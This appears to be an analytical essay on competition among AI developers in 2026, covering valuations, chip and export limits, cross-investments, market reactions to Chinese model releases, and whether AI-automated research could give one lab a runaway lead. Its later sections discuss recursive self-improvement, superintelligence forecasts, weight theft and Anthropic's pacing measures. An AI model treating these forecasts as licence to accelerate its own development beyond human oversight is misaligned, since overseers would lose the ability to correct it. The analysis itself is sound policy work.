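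The 2026 figures fit a shared market somewhat better than a winner-take-all one. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $852 billion in its spring round (IT之家, 2026, *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%*) to $1.25 trillion in November, even though Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue. Investors might instead have decided that a single winner would earn much more than they had thought. Both companies' valuations also fell short of earlier hopes. OpenAI had first sought $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*), and investors had expected $2 trillion for Anthropic, which went public at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). But AI shares were falling generally that autumn, which would lower both valuations under either explanation.

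Investors could also narrow the field themselves. Pejic argues that Anthropic's listing gives them a reason to avoid OpenAI, whose losses are much larger, and that the race is now between Anthropic and Google. It seems premature to rule out OpenAI, which had just raised $11 billion and whose newest model roughly tied for first place that month. But Pejic is right that losing investors is a real risk for OpenAI, because it needs new money much more urgently than Google does.

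### Chips, power and export controls

Some shortages last for months or years no matter how much a company can pay. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Anthropic scrambled for cloud deals when demand for its coding and office tools surprised it, as described in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. According to capefearadvisors, Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that it depends on the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and on the three makers of a specialised type of memory.

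Musk argues that power, cooling and buildings now limit AI more than chips do (Сизов (2026), in *Успіх SpaceX у сфері штучного інтелекту перевершує очікування інвесторів*). He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX sells that kind of capacity. SpaceX has about 1.7 gigawatts of computing, which uses as much electricity as more than a million American homes.

Chip shortages can protect a leader that booked capacity early, since even a well-funded rival may have to wait for chips. They also stop the leader from taking the whole market. If the leader has enough chips to meet only 60% of demand, the other 40% goes to rivals, even if their models are worse.

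Chinese developers are also limited by American export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly than its best product, and DeepSeek used it to train V3. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, but in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

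Chinese developers have trained models that are only months behind despite the export controls. The controls may do more to limit how many customers those developers can serve and how many experiments they can run. Serving a popular model can take far more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity. This doesn't prove that the controls were responsible, because Anthropic, which can buy any American chip, also ran short.

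Government money makes Chinese investment harder to interpret. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* describes state-guided funds, public spending on computing centres and vouchers that lower companies' computing bills. A developer with this support can keep competing even if private investors expect no profit.

### Cloud companies that own shares in their rivals

Several of the largest investors in Anthropic and OpenAI are also their suppliers or competitors. According to capefearadvisors, Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon owned 14.6% after the November sale. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of notes that it can convert into a fixed number of Anthropic shares, which were worth about $153 billion at the offering price. If it could convert all of the notes, it would own 23.6%. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft also own part of OpenAI, and Microsoft put $1 billion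 into Anthropic in November.

These investments are partly a way to keep a good customer. Anthropic owes Microsoft at least $47 billion for computing up to 2033, many times what Microsoft has just invested. Broadcom, which supplies chips, also lends Anthropic money to rent computing. The 9% interest is added to the debt, so each dollar borrowed grows to $1.54 after five years (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

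Owning part of a rival slightly weakens the incentive to undercut it. If Gemini took $1 billion of yearly profit from Anthropic, Google would lose $134 million of that through its shares, and more if Anthropic then bought less computing from it. Google would still gain far more than it lost, so the shares alone don't give it a reason to stop competing. They also weaken Google's incentive to use its position as a supplier to squeeze Anthropic, one of the risks that worried Narechania and Sitaraman.

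The shares bring little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and that a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Partners can still have influence through their contracts. Google, for example, can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo.

Cross-holdings also make investment a worse guide to what companies believe. Google's $10 billion purchase of Anthropic shares in November isn't evidence of how confident it is in Gemini, because Google profits if either succeeds. A company that sells computing to several developers earns money from the contest between them, so Amazon could profit from an all-pay contest between Anthropic and OpenAI even if most of their other investors lost money.

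These relationships are hard to trace fully from outside. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts. Only four appear in both Anthropic's prospectus and the other company's 2026 filings.

### How markets reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices partly indicate which companies investors expect a new rival to hurt. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, an October 2026 paper from the Bank of Italy, compares price changes around two Chinese releases. Markets took several days to react to R1, so the period it measures for R1 begins after the release. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares in July 2026, so the paper uses futures on their value, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges.

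| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Anthropic (futures) | | −1.8% |
| OpenAI (futures) | | −5.0% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | | −35.1% |

The overall falls were almost the same, but they hit different companies. According to the paper, R1 was news about costs. If developers could train good models so cheaply, they might need far fewer chips, so Nvidia fell most. Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, since running the Artificial Analysis tests on it cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, investors learned instead that one more company could supply a nearly leading model. This was worst for Z.ai and MiniMax, which sold similar models and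 had little else to sell.

On this reading, investors thought the American leaders had advantages that a rival cannot get by publishing good model weights. Their models come with tools such as Claude Code, switching would be a nuisance for their customers, and they have their own user data. Banks, hospitals and governments also want a supplier they can hold liable if something goes wrong, which they don't get by downloading an open model. The paper concludes that open models shift profits within the industry without eliminating them.

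The evidence for this is fairly weak. The paper does not adjust for other news or claim that the releases caused the price changes. Both periods fell in earnings season, and the second overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The futures may also be a poor measure of the two laboratories' value, because few people trade them.

Two of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Alibaba's small fall might mean that investors valued its cloud business and customers, but it could also mean that AI models were only a small part of the company's value. If they made up 5% of that value and lost a third of their worth, Alibaba's shares would fall by less than 2%. Alphabet fits the explanation badly because it has about as many of these advantages as any company in the table, yet it fell further than Nvidia or either American laboratory.

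Investors can also be wrong, as they seem to have been about chips after R1. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, because cheaper models led people to use far more AI.

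## Whether automated AI research would let a leader pull away

So far, followers have stayed within months of the leaders, but people have done most of the research. Some forecasters expect the gap to widen once AI does most of it, because the developer with the best model would then also have the best researchers and could run thousands of copies of them. They call this recursive self-improvement, since each model helps build a better successor. Korinek and Vipra described the same process in 2024, when there was little sign that it had started. There is much more evidence now, nearly all of it from Anthropic.

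### A four-month lead at three times the speed

Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a follower and both improve their models at the same speed. Once a developer's models reach a certain threshold, they triple the speed of its research. The leader reaches this threshold first, and in the four months before the follower reaches it, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 12 months at the original speed. After that, both work at triple speed.

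The follower still reaches every level four months after the leader, but the gap in capability has tripled. Starting from the recent average of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap has grown from about 5 points to 14. Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra with a 5-point lead, so a 14-point gap could be worth a lot to customers with difficult work.

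Now suppose the speed doubles again with every further 12 months' worth of progress. The leader makes the first 12 months' worth in four months, the next 12 in two months, the next in one month, and so on. Or suppose the speed doubles only once more, because there isn't enough computing power to go faster.

| Months since the leader reached the threshold | Gap if speed stays at triple | Gap if speed keeps doubling | Gap if speed stops at six times |
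|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 7 | 12 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 12 | no limit | 24 |
| 12 | 12 | no limit | 24 |

The gaps are measured in months of progress at the original speed. Each gap equals the four-month lag times the leader's average speed over the previous four months. The third column becomes infinite by month eight, which can't happen in reality, so something would have to slow the leader down.

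The time lag grows only if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did at the same level of capability, for example because it has fewer chips or can no longer learn the leader's methods. Otherwise, customers who are happy with a fixed level of capability can buy it from the follower four months later. To win the whole market permanently, the leader would have to turn its temporary lead into a lasting advantage, such as enough revenue to buy most of the new chips.

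### What METR measured at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results. A summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), describes about 15 interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

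METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding as a doubling in the speed of AI development, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most real work.

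METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

With models from all developers included, METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic is pulling away, but METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The public rankings don't show a runaway lead either, since OpenAI roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 about a week after its release.

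METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might speed up its competitors, so it evidently thinks followers could still learn from its methods. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The other measures are weaker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But an engineer who used to spend half her time on code and now does that half eight times as fast would do her whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge their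 own speed-up.

### Why the speed-up could compound

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If better methods normally provide 60% of a developer's progress and more training compute provides the other 40%, doubling total progress through methods alone requires them to improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

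Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of improvement takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the necessary increase at perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

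Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes elsewhere, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring, however many people it added. If she is right, a follower can't make up for a weaker research model by recruiting the leader's engineers.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions mainly because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In one of the simple models they use, by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can sustain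 the acceleration.

These forecasts are about how fast AI will improve, so they support a runaway lead only if followers can't speed up soon after the leader does. The group's model also failed to predict what METR found. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the model uses the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers to estimate when a company would rather give up its engineers than its AI. That August, the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

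### Harder ideas and scarce experiments

Whether better software is enough depends partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that twice the efficiency provides twice as much research labour. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

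2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.4, each doubling takes 18% less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, and progress slows down.

This calculation assumes that research needs only labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes experiments:

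software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If the computing available for experiments stays fixed, the exponent in the first formula becomes 1/r − 0.55. With r at 1.4, each doubling then takes 12% longer than the last, so progress no longer accelerates. Acceleration would require r above about 1.8. The actual outcome could fall between this case and the first formula's, since better methods may also reduce the computing each experiment needs.

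Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing for them. Taking this into account lowers his estimate of AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to below half. This is plausible, because Anthropic's research computing costs grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to the earlier estimates from its prospectus. In Greenblatt's formula, five times as much computing would double the rate of progress even with no extra labour. But Anthropic's research computing was already growing before October 2025, so only growth beyond the earlier trend could explain an acceleration.

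If experiments are the main limit, the advantage goes to whoever can pay for chips and get them delivered. Google could then keep up more easily than a start-up with an equally good research model.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR tested for the limit that worries Tadepalli.

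### What followers can buy or steal

In the three-times example, the follower gets no help from AI until its own model reaches the threshold. In practice, it could use another developer's model. Suppose the leader starts selling its threshold model after two months, and the follower uses it to triple its own research speed. The gap then stops growing at eight months' worth of progress instead of 12, and the lag falls from four months to about 2.7.

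Public models are already becoming more useful for automating AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research and say these abilities are getting harder to measure.

A leader can avoid helping its rivals by keeping its best model for its own research. How fast progress seems to be already depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this reading. Including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

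Even a follower with access to the same model might not be able to use it as heavily. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. That comparison is loose, and the gap would be much smaller for a well-funded rival.

No comparable public assessment of OpenAI exists, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's internal lead is larger or smaller than its public one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee it and how developers allocate their computing power. If Anthropic's rivals published the same figures, outsiders could at least see whether one company was automating much faster than the rest.

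A follower could close the gap faster through theft than through research. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. In the example, a follower that stole the leader's newest model after four months would gain 12 months' worth of progress at once, instead of the four it would have gained before the speed-up. The follower would still need chips to run the model, and a country with fewer chips could run fewer copies.

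However, ordinary leaks might become less common. If AI does most of the research, fewer people may need to know how the methods work, and a rival would learn less by hiring the leader's employees.

### "Closing the loop" as a business plan

Anthropic uses the phrase "closing the loop" for a possible future stage at which AI agents build and train models themselves. In June it said it had not reached this stage and that reaching it was not inevitable. But Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that closing the loop was Anthropic's core business plan. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

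If Anthropic really believes this, it expects its rivals to automate their research too. That expectation is at least as consistent with a market in which several firms must keep spending on automation to keep up with each other as with one in which the first firm to automate wins permanently.

Anthropic also told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that this requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. She thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

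### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures to slow the company's work. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

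Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the leader in the example stopped all work for six weeks, its lead would shrink from four months to about 2.6, and the eventual gap would shrink from 12 months' worth of progress to about eight.

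But Anthropic delayed only the pre-training run, and its other research continued. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

He expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over research. It would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than 14 days because the wait applies to each new model and pushes back every model after it. But it stays fairly short because researchers can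 keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Critics consider the wait far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Claude might need six more generations after self-improvement takes off. Even if research stopped completely during each wait, the six waits would add only 84 days.

Even a few weeks could matter for competition, though. If only Anthropic waited, a four-week delay would use up more than a third of a typical 11-week lead. Amodei has said that Anthropic has previously given up revenue and substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes doesn't. He had understood the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone,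 so the November measures went somewhat further than he expected.

Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers in the United States to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He would prefer a longer wait. He also favours caps on the computing power used for AI research, which would slow developers more if experiments are the main limit on progress.

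A common rule would leave the American developers in the same order but narrow the capability gaps between them, because each month of lag would represent less progress. Developers outside the rule, including Chinese ones, would gain on all of them. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed voluntary limits on pre-training loss. As Kaplan explains, a developer would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. A leader that kept to a limit its rivals ignored could lose its lead within months.
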